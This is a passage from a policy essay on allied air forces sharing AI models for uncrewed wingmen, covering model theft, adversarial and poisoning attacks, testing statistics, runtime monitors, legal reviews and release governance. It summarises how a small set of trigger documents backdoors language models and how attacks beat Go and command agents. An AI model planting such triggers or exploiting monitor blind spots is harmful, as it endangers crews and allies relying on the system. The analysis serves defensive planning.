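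The aircraft can also erase its key on command or automatically. Jamming can block the command, and an automatic trigger can go off by mistake, for example when a wingman loses its link behind a mountain. If that happened on one flight in 1,000, a force that flew 40 wingmen once a day would lose the use of a healthy one about every 25 days. Anti-tamper hardware also wipes the key when somebody opens the computer. This can delay a well-equipped laboratory, but each wreck gives it another chance, and with a shared model the wrecks can come from any partner.

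None of these measures is enough if the captor can switch the computer on and feed it simulated sensor data. Wang and colleagues worked only from KataGo's responses, without access to its parameters. A flight computer should therefore run the model only with an authorisation that expires after the mission. The squadron should issue that authorisation itself, because otherwise the protection would recreate the dependence on the supplier's network.

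#### How much secrecy protects

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing a model. They trained a small network that classified images correctly 73 per cent of the time, then altered the images to mislead it.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
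| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and network design | 10% |
| Its network design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Stealing the model made the attack stronger, but the attack was already very effective without it. A partner that holds the training data and the design is nearly as sensitive a target as one that holds the model. These figures come from attacks that altered digital images directly to fool a simple classifier. In the field, an enemy would have to change how a real object looks to a sensor, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that older ways of hiding objects are often cheaper and more effective. They also found that combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk.

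An enemy inside a partner's network could alter a model's input data directly, without changing anything physical. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on an agent that commanded a simulated army in the game StarCraft II. Small changes to its input data led it to make poor decisions, and fully trained agents seemed more vulnerable than partly trained ones. These tests made strong assumptions, since the attacker knew the agent's entire neural network and could alter the data before the agent received it. But a stolen model would give an enemy that knowledge, and a compromised data link could give it that access, because a coalition's wingmen may get their picture of the battle over an ally's link. The two breaches would therefore be much more dangerous together than separately.

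#### Why a model is harder to replace than a key

When an air force loses an encryption key, it can generate a random new one and distribute it within hours or days. The new key has nothing in common with the old one, so knowing the old key doesn't help the enemy break it. Replacing a decision model takes longer, because developers have to train and test the new model and pilots have to learn how it behaves. Even Centaur took about six months to reach its first flights. The replacement may also keep the old weakness, as the Go program with a different network did, because the same training method tends to produce the same mistakes.

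Zhang and colleagues estimate that a small patch would take days to weeks to develop and hours to install, but that retraining people would take weeks. They give no fixed time for noticing an attack, which depends on luck and on how often somebody checks. An ally that blames its losses on bad weather or poor tactics could leave every partner exposed for months.

### Corruption at the source

An enemy who corrupts a shared model's training data or software doesn't need to capture anything, because the partners will distribute the fault themselves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) shows how little data this can take in language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack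 failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

The 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. When Souly and colleagues further trained existing models on a smaller, specialised dataset, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. In a related experiment, long training on clean data gradually weakened the effect of the poisoning.

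The figure of 250 doesn't apply to flight policies, because they learn mainly in a simulator rather than from public text that anyone can add to. An attacker would have to gain access to the simulator, the reward or the training code. That is harder, but a change there could affect everything the model learns. Target-recognition models are more like language models in this respect, because partners may pool images from many sources. Australia, Britain and the United States might do this for the kind of model they exchanged in 2023. If one partner's images contain a hidden trigger, clean images from the other four may not protect the model.

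Random testing is unlikely to find such a trigger. If it occurs in one situation in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1 per cent chance of including it.

An adversary can also get in through the software build. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had inserted malicious code into network management software while the American company SolarWinds was building it. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. A signature shows that a file came from the supplier and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't rule out that the supplier's own computers were compromised.

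Ordinary intrusions are probably a greater danger than elaborate attacks on the model's mathematics. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says intrusions are often more practical for an attacker who has access to the system, and the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, probably most, attacks on military AI. AI tools that search software for flaws will presumably make intrusions easier, though the partners can use the same tools to check their own build servers. An alliance with a limited budget should secure those servers before it pays for defences against more elaborate attacks.

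### Defences and what they cost

#### Models in reserve

The partners can keep a different model in storage and switch to it if they think the enemy has learned to beat the current one. Zhang and colleagues considered dividing the training data among several such models, but found that this generally did more harm than good, because each model learned from less data and was weaker. This is less of a problem where a simulator can generate more training data. The partners would then mainly need more computing, a second set of tests and time for pilots to practise with an aircraft that behaves differently.

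How much protection a reserve model gives is less certain. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tried 432 settings for training attackers against each of six defended agents. The settings that produced the strongest attackers mostly differed from one agent to another. This suggests that an enemy would have to repeat much of its work, but the comparison doesn't test whether a finished attack on one agent also works on another. The Go experiments also show that the idea behind an attack can still work when the exact attack fails. A reserve model should therefore be trained by a different method, and the partners should keep it out of exercises that the enemy can watch. It will then have flown less than the model it replaces, so its ordinary faults will be less well known.

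#### Varied tactics

A model that always responds in the same way is easier to exploit than one that varies its choices. Suppose a wingman evading a missile can break left or right, and survives 90 per cent of the time if the enemy guesses wrong but only 30 per cent if the enemy guesses right. If it always breaks left and the enemy knows this, it survives 30 per cent of the time. If it chooses at random, it survives 60 per cent of the time whatever the enemy expects. But if the enemy wrongly expects it to break right, it would survive 90 per cent of the time by always breaking left. Varying its choices therefore protects the model against an enemy who has studied it, but can do worse against one who hasn't.

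Random choices also make wingmen harder for allies to predict. To reduce this problem, the partners could load the same secret random number into their aircraft before each mission and use it to select one of several variants. Allies would then know which variant was in use, and the partners could change the number as easily as an encryption key. However, they would have to test every variant, and any weakness common to all of them would remain.

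#### Records of where everything came from

A provenance record lists who supplied each set of data, who changed it and which releases contain it. If one partner discovers an intrusion, the others can use the record to tell whether their aircraft are affected. Two countries can also build the software separately from the same source and compare the files, which would expose tampering on either build server. This comparison works less well for training, because small differences between computers can produce slightly different parameters from the same data. Keeping provenance records takes staff time, and they can't show that the data was sound when it arrived. A country may also object to a record that reveals which of its sensors collected an image.

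#### Different access for different partners

An alliance can give the full model, with its training data and simulator, only to the members with the best security. Other members can receive a sealed copy that they can run but not inspect, or a reduced version without the most sensitive tactics. In the earlier example, withholding the model from the fifth partner would cut the yearly chance of a leak from about 14 to 4 per cent.

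Sealing a copy gives limited protection, because a captor who gets it running can still study its responses. A reduced version derived from the full model may have the same weaknesses, so its capture could endanger every partner. Partners with different versions also lose some of the benefits of pooled testing and coordination. The country with the reduced version may lose more aircraft in the same battle, which its government would find hard to accept.

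### Secrecy between allies can hide faults

Critics of such restrictions can point out that a partner who can't inspect a model can't find its faults either. The history of Go programs supports them. KataGo was open to everyone, so outsiders found its weakness, gave the developers their game records and checked whether the repairs worked. The same kind of attack also beat FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent. Keeping FineArt's code private had not removed the weakness, which could be found by studying an open program.

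Publishing a weakness carries a risk in war that it doesn't carry in Go, because an enemy can use the weakness before every fleet has the correction. Every air force should learn quickly that a fault exists and in which conditions its pilots should not rely on the wingmen. But the exact sequence of moves that triggers the fault can stay with a small team of engineers from all the partner countries, who have full access to the model and spend their time trying to beat it.

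The lead country would have to admit foreign engineers to its most sensitive simulator, and it may well refuse. If it agrees, each smaller partner still has to trust the judgement of two or three of its own citizens, who can tell their government that the model is safe enough to fly but can't fully explain why.

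## Testing, reviewing and releasing a model across several air forces

Before fielding a weapon, a government usually wants test results, a legal opinion and a way to undo the decision, as well as engineers' approval. When allies share a model, each government wants all of this, and they may reach different conclusions.

Suppose that four allies fly ten wingmen each on release 4 of a shared model, which sometimes chases decoys. Their engineers retrain it and produce release 5. No alliance appears to have published a procedure for getting such a release to a multinational fleet, but the way air forces handle aircraft software today suggests something like this:

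| Step | Who decides | Evidence they need |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Joint engineering team | A record of what changed, and results on the situations that release 4 got wrong |
| Simulation | Joint test team | A limit on the failure rate, overall and for each kind of situation |
| Hardware in the loop | Joint test team and aircraft manufacturer | Proof that the model runs correctly on the real flight computer |
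| Live flight | Flight safety board of the country that owns the range | Results of the earlier steps and a way to end the flight safely |
| National acceptance | Each country's airworthiness authority and air force | Joint results, plus tests of national sensors, settings and mission data |
| Weapons review | Each defence ministry, on its lawyers' advice | What the model can select or recommend, and how often it is wrong |
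| Staged release | Joint release board | All national approvals and a rollback that crews have practised |
| Monitoring | Joint team, with reports from every squadron | Flight logs, pilots' overrides and near misses |
| Rollback | Each commander for national aircraft, the board for the whole fleet | Signs of a serious fault, before anyone has proved the cause |

The allies can do the first four steps together. Each government carries out its own acceptance and weapons review, so any of the four allies can keep release 5 off its own aircraft.

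### How many runs are enough

The joint team starts with simulated engagements. As the example of five air forces showed, 200 clean engagements rule out failure rates above about 1.5 per cent. For *n* independent runs and a failure rate of *p*, the same calculation is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is

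*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the team needs about 3,000 clean runs to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001, or one engagement in 1,000. With one failure it needs about 4,700 runs, and with two about 6,300. The team should set the test plan before it starts, because if it keeps adding runs until the result looks good, it can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

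Even a good model will often fail a test that allows no failures. A model that fails once in 2,000 engagements is twice as reliable as required, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 28,000 engagements. A longer test that tolerates a few failures takes more computing but rejects fewer good models.

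The runs must also be independent, and simulated runs often aren't. A team can easily produce 3,000 runs by taking 60 scenarios and varying each one 50 times. If *m* is the number of variations and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario, the runs are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 510, and the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. New scenarios are therefore worth much more than new variations, although somebody has to invent them.

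### Pooling runs between countries

If the four allies each contribute 750 clean runs, together they can support a limit of 0.1 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for each alone. The results can be combined only if all four tested the same software with the same sensors and mission data under comparable conditions.

Now suppose each country retrains release 5 for its own tactics and tests its version 750 times, again without a failure. Together, the 3,000 runs still give an upper limit of about 0.1 per cent for the average failure rate of the four versions. But the average would also be 0.1 per cent if three versions never failed and the fourth failed 0.4 per cent of the time, so no country can claim the 0.1 per cent limit for the version it flies.

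Tests of the original release are still somewhat useful, since a lightly retrained model probably behaves much like the original. However, small changes in training can alter behaviour in situations where nobody intended a change. Each country should at least retest the model in the situations that caused trouble before, along with a random sample of the rest.

### Errors that every run shares

More runs reduce the effect of chance but do not correct mistakes in the simulator. Suppose the simulator misrepresents a kind of jamming that occurs in 1 per cent of real engagements, and release 5 fails in half of those engagements. The real failure rate is then at least 0.5 per cent, five times the limit that 3,000 clean runs appeared to establish. Even three million runs would not reveal the problem, because the simulated jamming does not make the model fail.

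Comparing results across national simulators can reveal some simulator errors. If release 5 passes in three simulators and fails in a fourth, at least one is probably wrong, and engineers can look for the error by measuring real equipment. Using different simulators conflicts somewhat with pooling test results, which requires matching conditions. The allies could do most of their runs on a common simulator and a few hundred on each national one.

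Good models of enemy weapons are scarce. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), warns that rivals are developing weapons faster than testers can produce validated, detailed models of them. Recent American programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. The office rejected only one test plan and one overall test strategy in the 2025 financial year, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). In both cases the programme lacked the resources to validate its simulations.

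Hardware-in-the-loop testing removes some of the assumptions by loading release 5 onto the real flight computer and feeding it simulated sensor signals. A decision that takes 40 milliseconds on the training computers might take 120 on a hot flight computer, so the model would act on out-of-date positions. The test rigs normally run in real time, so 3,000 ten-minute engagements take 500 hours, or about five days on four rigs working around the clock. Flying the same engagements at two a day would take more than four years. DOT&E wants the Pentagon to invest in this kind of facility for autonomous systems.

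#### Tests with allied aircraft

A test set should also include friendly aircraft. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and British investigators thought its criteria for that class were too broad.

In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic imagines a targeting model that labels a coalition partner's Soviet-designed T-72 tank hostile with 89 per cent confidence, because every T-72 in its training data belonged to an enemy. Air forces face the same problem, since several NATO members have flown the Soviet-designed MiG-29. Ruzic wants every targeting model to pass tests with allied, non-NATO and captured equipment, including with degraded sensors and no communications, before it leaves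 controlled testing.

This proposal is probably his most useful for a wingman coalition, but it needs a lot of data. The allies care about the error rate for each type of aircraft, because a model with a low average error rate could still often misidentify one type. Testing for an error rate of no more than 1 per cent for each of 12 allied types takes 300 error-free runs per type, or 3,600 in all. A limit of 0.1 per cent takes 36,000.

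Ruzic acknowledges the expense. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle, since few governments will disclose exactly how their stealth fighters look on radar. A government could instead run the shared model on its own computers and report only how often the model was wrong.

### What a runtime monitor can catch

Some rare failures will remain however well the allies test. Runtime assurance, the subject of the SAMURAI project between Japan and the United States, limits the damage from some of them. A monitor detects when the aircraft is about to cross a fixed limit, such as a minimum height or a closed border, and switches control to a simple backup controller.

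The monitor has to act while the backup can still save the aircraft. Suppose a wingman is descending at 150 metres per second. If the backup takes half a second to respond, the aircraft loses 75 metres. If the aircraft then pulls five g, it loses roughly another 290 metres before it levels out. With a 100-metre margin, the monitor has to intervene at about 465 metres above the ground. If the threshold is lower, the backup may be too late, and if it is much higher, the monitor will interrupt legitimate low flying.

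The F-16 already has a system of this kind, which takes over when the pilot is about to hit the ground and has saved more than ten pilots. Attacking the wrong aircraft is harder to define than hitting the ground.

Suppose release 5 of the model labels an allied transport as an enemy bomber. The wingman stays above its minimum height, keeps inside its assigned area and asks the pilot for permission to fire. The pilot sees a plausible target and agrees. The wingman has broken no limit, so the monitor does nothing. A rule that allows shots only at hostile aircraft would not help if the monitor relied on the same model to identify them. The monitor would need a separate source, such as an identification signal or a second recognition model, and each addition makes it harder to verify.

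If release 5 fails in 0.1 per cent of engagements and 80 per cent of those failures involve breaking a fixed limit, a monitor that catches 99 per cent of such cases reduces the failure rate to about 0.021 per cent. A perfect monitor would reduce it to 0.020 per cent, so the allies would do better to spend their remaining money on target recognition than on improving the monitor.

### What the CCA flights have shown

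Live flights are too few to establish a low failure rate. Thirty flights without a failure show only that the rate is probably below about 10 per cent. Live flights are more useful for checking the simulator. The team uses it to predict what release 5 will do on each flight, compares the prediction with the recording, and corrects the simulator where the two differ.

The US programme has published a fairly clear sequence of flight tests. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 (Department of War, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Takes to Air for Flight Testing*). By mid-February 2026 both CCA types were making semi-autonomous flights using software from outside suppliers (U.S. Air Force, *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture*, 2026). Later that month the service began flights with inert weapons attached, to check the structure, handling and compatibility before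 any live release (U.S. Air Force, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*). The missile shot at a digital target followed in July.

Ordinary operators joined the testing unusually early. In the spring, members of the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit flew daily sorties with the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* reports that they loaded weapons, started the automatic taxi and take-off, and gave the aircraft tasks in flight, without engineers or test pilots in control. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* describes a later exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada that went beyond the usual flight-test setting. In Ohio in August, Air Force Materiel Command had five companies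 demonstrate portable command centres for the aircraft.

The order is sensible because each riskier step follows a safer one. Early use by operators should also reveal problems that test pilots work around without noticing. But the announcements don't give the number of engagements, the share that went wrong or the conditions in which the software performed poorly, so an ally would have to ask for the underlying results to calculate a failure rate.

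### The Pentagon's independent testers

DOT&E reports to Congress on whether weapons work in realistic conditions, but its latest annual report, published in March 2026, has no chapter on the CCA for an ally to rely on. That isn't surprising, since the report covers the year to 30 September 2025 and the first CCA flew only a month before that year ended.

In the report, DOT&E judged the tests adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. One reason for the shortfalls was that the tested system differed from the one troops received. This would be a constant risk with a decision model that changes every few months. In ten of its 28 system reports, the office could not assess at least one major aspect of performance because it had too little data from early testing.

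The office has also lost most of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he estimated the change would save $300 million a year. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) notes that the number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173. This was partly because DOT&E merged some entries, but the number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about two to nearly six.

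GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the office's remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The gap in oversight is widest in fast-track procurement, where the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on the main route in February 2026. Its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid operational tests required by law.

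Newer plans would bring testing closer to the people who want the weapons. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Hegseth launched the project on 30 September 2026 to prepare a command for autonomous warfare, and one joint task force is due to handle operational testing, training and deployment. That may speed up useful feedback, but a task force that has to deploy a system on time has a reason to judge it leniently.

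Allies should therefore ask Washington for test plans and raw results as well as conclusions. In return, they could offer well-documented tests of their own. DOT&E already runs an international programme under which countries use each other's test ranges, and because it is overstretched, it might welcome such tests from Australia or the Netherlands.

### National acceptance and NATO's principles

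Each country's airworthiness authority must decide whether release 5 is safe to fly, and its air force must decide whether the release is good enough to fight with. If they trust the joint test results, they don't need to repeat all the tests and can concentrate on national differences, such as their own mission data and radio equipment. European military airworthiness authorities already have a process for recognising one another's work, which would be a good starting point.

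NATO gives its members common terms for responsible AI but less help with test evidence. Its 2021 AI strategy set out six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability bears most directly on a release because it includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The US Defense Department's principles, adopted in 2020, overlap heavily with NATO's.

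The principles don't set test thresholds, so one ally could require a failure rate below 0.1 per cent before calling a model reliable while another accepts 1 per cent. NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard in early 2023 and aimed to finish that year. The alliance's revised strategy of 2024 put more emphasis on a shared network for testing and evaluation. NATO does not appear to have published a certificate that an air force could accept in place of its own tests of a combat model.

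A useful certificate would specify the exact release, aircraft, sensors and conditions it covers, and give the failure rate with its confidence limit. It would lapse whenever anyone retrained the model. General approval of a supplier or its development process would be much easier to agree on, but a squadron would learn little from it about any particular release.

### When does retraining make a new weapon?

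Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty binds the parties to the protocol, which include Australia, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States and Turkey are the only NATO members that have not joined, and the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy instead.

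Buying a weapon that an ally has reviewed doesn't remove the buyer's duty to review it. States also have different treaty obligations, and the article doesn't require them to publish their reviews. Four allies could therefore examine the same release and reach different conclusions without comparing their reasoning. They would save time by sharing technical findings, such as misidentification rates, while each ministry kept its legal judgement private.

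The article doesn't specify how much a weapon must change to count as new. For a decision model, the most practical test is whether the change affects what the aircraft may attack or how well a human can check the choice:

| Change in the release | New review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better fuel planning | No, but the engineers should tell the lawyers | Targets and weapons stay the same |
| New manoeuvres to evade missiles | Probably not | The choice of targets stays the same, unless the manoeuvres affect when or where the aircraft fires |
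| Recognition of another type of target | Yes | The model may confuse it with civilian or allied aircraft |
| An earlier cue to fire | Yes | The pilot has less time to check the target |
| Learning during flight | Yes, before first use | The model can change after the lawyers have finished |

Small changes can add up to a large one, so the lawyers should compare each release with the last version they examined in full. If they compare it only with the previous release, they may never see how much the model has changed since that examination.

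#### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules on autonomy are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It dates from 2012, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the latest revision. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

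The directive calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the directive did not contain the phrase "human in the loop", although many people believe it requires one. A panel of senior officials reviews weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action, unless an exemption applies. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through this process, but no major new restrictions.

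A CCA that fires only at a target chosen by a person would normally count as semi-autonomous, so it would need realistic testing and a legal review but not the senior review. A software release could change the category. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If a later release let the aircraft start an engagement while a pilot only watched, the United States might have to conduct a senior review, and the allies would have good reason to conduct new reviews too.

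Annual revisions of the directive could also change the American categories while the software stays the same. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that people already confuse the terms. An agreement between allies should therefore describe the permitted behaviour instead of referring to "semi-autonomous" aircraft.

American policy on counter-drone weapons shows how governments may try to keep safety and legal reviews from slowing releases. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a policy of not repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The policy also requires the services to share completed legal reviews and generally to finish new ones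 within ten days. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon soon issued a corrected version. A similar rule for wingmen would save a lot of work, but it would give great power to whoever decides that a change isn't material, so that person should not work for the team that made the change.

### Mixed versions or a shared fault

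Suppose all four countries have approved release 5. If they install it on every aircraft overnight, any hidden fault will reach all 40 wingmen. If two countries install it and two wait, the fleet will be less able to act together.

For example, if release 4 follows a "north first" convention and release 5 follows "south first", two aircraft on different releases can attack the same target when jamming stops them from announcing their choices. With 20 aircraft on each release, about half of all possible pairs would be mixed.

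The allies can avoid much of this by updating formation by formation instead of country by country. The first stage might be a single formation of four, with one aircraft from each country. At one flight per aircraft a day, the formation would make 120 flights in 30 days. A fault that occurs on average once in 50 flights has a 91 per cent chance of appearing in that time, but one that occurs once in 1,000 flights has only an 11 per cent chance. A fault that only enemy jamming can trigger may not appear at all. Staged release is good at catching common faults in ordinary flying, and the faulty CrowdStrike update needed the same kind of check.

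In wartime, delaying a release for a trial can lose more aircraft than it saves. If the coalition loses one aircraft a week because release 4 mistakes decoys for real targets, it will lose about four during a 30-day trial of release 5. If release 5 has a 2 per cent chance of containing a fault that would destroy 20 aircraft at once, updating every air force immediately would lose 0.4 aircraft on average, a tenth as many. But the coalition might not accept a one in 50 chance of losing 20 aircraft just before a decisive battle. The partners should agree in peacetime who may shorten the trial, because they won't have time to negotiate this during a war.

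They should also limit how many versions are in service. With two releases, testers must check three combinations: old with old, old with new, and new with new. If each of four countries has its own variant of both releases, there are eight versions and 36 combinations.

Besides a release number, the version record should identify the trained parameters, the surrounding code, the mission data file, the national settings and the sensor software, since a change in any of these can alter what the aircraft does. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that new Pentagon rules similarly require software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. During a handover, a wingman could send a short code for its exact configuration, so that a foreign pilot's display can warn of an unfamiliar version.

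### Monitoring and rollback

After the release, the joint team looks for signs that the model behaves differently in service. One convenient sign is how often pilots override it. If pilots overrode release 4 on 1 per cent of flights, the team would expect two overrides in 200 flights with release 5. Six or more would occur less than 2 per cent of the time if the override rate had not changed, so six is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. Four countries together reach 200 flights much sooner than one, provided that they share at least their counts of flights and overrides. Some may prefer to withhold the full recordings, which show how their pilots fight.

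To allow a rollback, each aircraft needs a stored copy of release 4 that works with its current sensors, data files and flight computer. A hardware change can break that compatibility. According to DOT&E, older F-35s already had some of the combat functions that were switched off when new jets arrived, so presumably the older software could not simply run on the new jets' computers. Each change of hardware should therefore include a test that the previous release still works.

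Rolling back to the earlier model also restores its weaknesses, so crews would again have to watch for decoys. An enemy who knew this might try to provoke a rollback, for example by creating situations where pilots tend to override the model. The allies should keep the exact rollback triggers secret and let a person make the final decision to roll back.

### Who may stop a release

Ruzic wants red teams to attack a model before its release and to have formal authority to block the release. The teams would include data scientists, planners, electronic warfare specialists and coalition liaison officers. He writes that a programme manager can currently acknowledge a red team's findings and still field the system by declaring the risk acceptable.

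He is right that a red team that can only advise will often be overruled when a deadline is near. But a capable red team will nearly always find a flaw. The Go programs kept losing to newly trained adversaries even after several rounds of repairs, and a rule that a model must survive every attack would probably stop every release. The allies would need to agree in advance which findings block a release, such as a repeatable way to make a wingman target a friendly aircraft. Other findings could go to the release board with a deadline for correction.

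A coalition must also decide whose red team can block a release. If any national team can block it for everyone, the most cautious country controls releases for the whole fleet. It might be better to let a joint team block the common release and let each government override that decision in writing for its own aircraft. A country that did so would fly a version its partners had rejected, and they could refuse to fly beside it.

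Ruzic answers the objection about delay by arguing that a few weeks of testing do less harm than the months of suspended operations that could follow an attack on an ally. This argument is plausible for a new system in peacetime, but weaker when the release corrects a fault that is already causing aircraft losses, as in the decoy example.

Finally, he proposes that commanders in theatre should know in advance when they may disable a model, how their forces will work without it, and how to preserve the evidence. Small Wars Journal applies this mainly to software that recommends targets to people, who can go back to doing the work by hand. A wingman in the air still needs something to fly it, so disabling should have several levels: withdrawing permission to use weapons, returning to base on flight autonomy alone, grounding the fleet and going back to the previous release.

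The first two should be available to the pilot or controller within seconds. Commanders can decide on grounding, and the joint board can decide on a rollback for the whole fleet. A stop should need less evidence than a restart, but false alarms are disruptive. If each of four countries had a 1 per cent chance of stopping the fleet unnecessarily in any month, the chance of at least one unnecessary stop in a year would be 38 per cent. It is safer to let each country immediately stop only its own aircraft and warn the others.

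The supplier should not be able to stop the fleet on its own. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that NSPM-11 bars vendors from disabling, without approval, AI models that the US military has deployed. An ally with the same software can't assume that this protects its own aircraft, so its contract should include the same ban and require the approval to come from its own government.

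## Deciding who commands and who answers

An alliance can agree on who may stop a faulty model without knowing who is responsible if someone dies before it is stopped. The best-documented precedents come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days, killing three people. In both cases, an aircraft was mistaken for a missile and human operators fired in response. The US military disciplined nobody for either incident.

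### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The computer recognised these missiles partly by their flight path and partly by their failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

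The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how a Tornado came to look like such a missile on 22 March:

1. The Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait, and its flight path met the computer's criteria. These covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of the ones Iraq was known to have.
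2. The battery sent an encrypted IFF query and got no reply. The most likely reason was a power failure in the Tornado's equipment that gave the crew no warning.
3. Every coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.
4. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.
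5. The screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired under their rules for self-defence.

The board of inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, because the aircraft was about to change course. But the US Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The board listed eight contributory factors, including return routes planned without regard to the Patriots' positions and misleading instructions for aircraft without working IFF. Correcting any one of several factors might have saved the two airmen, so it is hard to attribute their deaths to one person or one software fault.

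On 2 April a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre. The command centre and then a second battery made the same mistake. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made all three increasingly confident, and the command centre ordered two launches, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

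The Defense Science Board criticised the IFF system, which had also performed badly in exercises, and the poor exchange of data between air defence units. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots mistakenly engaged a friendly aircraft in two of them, or about one in 20,000. Because Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of their 11 targets on these figures. A coalition that dominates the air would have the same problem with its wingmen, so it should ask what share of "hostile" labels will be wrong as well as how often the model is right.

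US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command also decided against disciplinary action over the F/A-18. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not want any. After the US Navy shot down one of its own jets over the Red Sea in December 2024, investigators found that aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat and accountability seemed lacking, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). An agreement that deals only with punishment would not address much of that complaint.

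Britain also had no power to make the US Army fix Patriot. Its board could only recommend that the Americans receive its full report and that British liaison officers follow up on the US Army's response.

### If several air forces had the same fault

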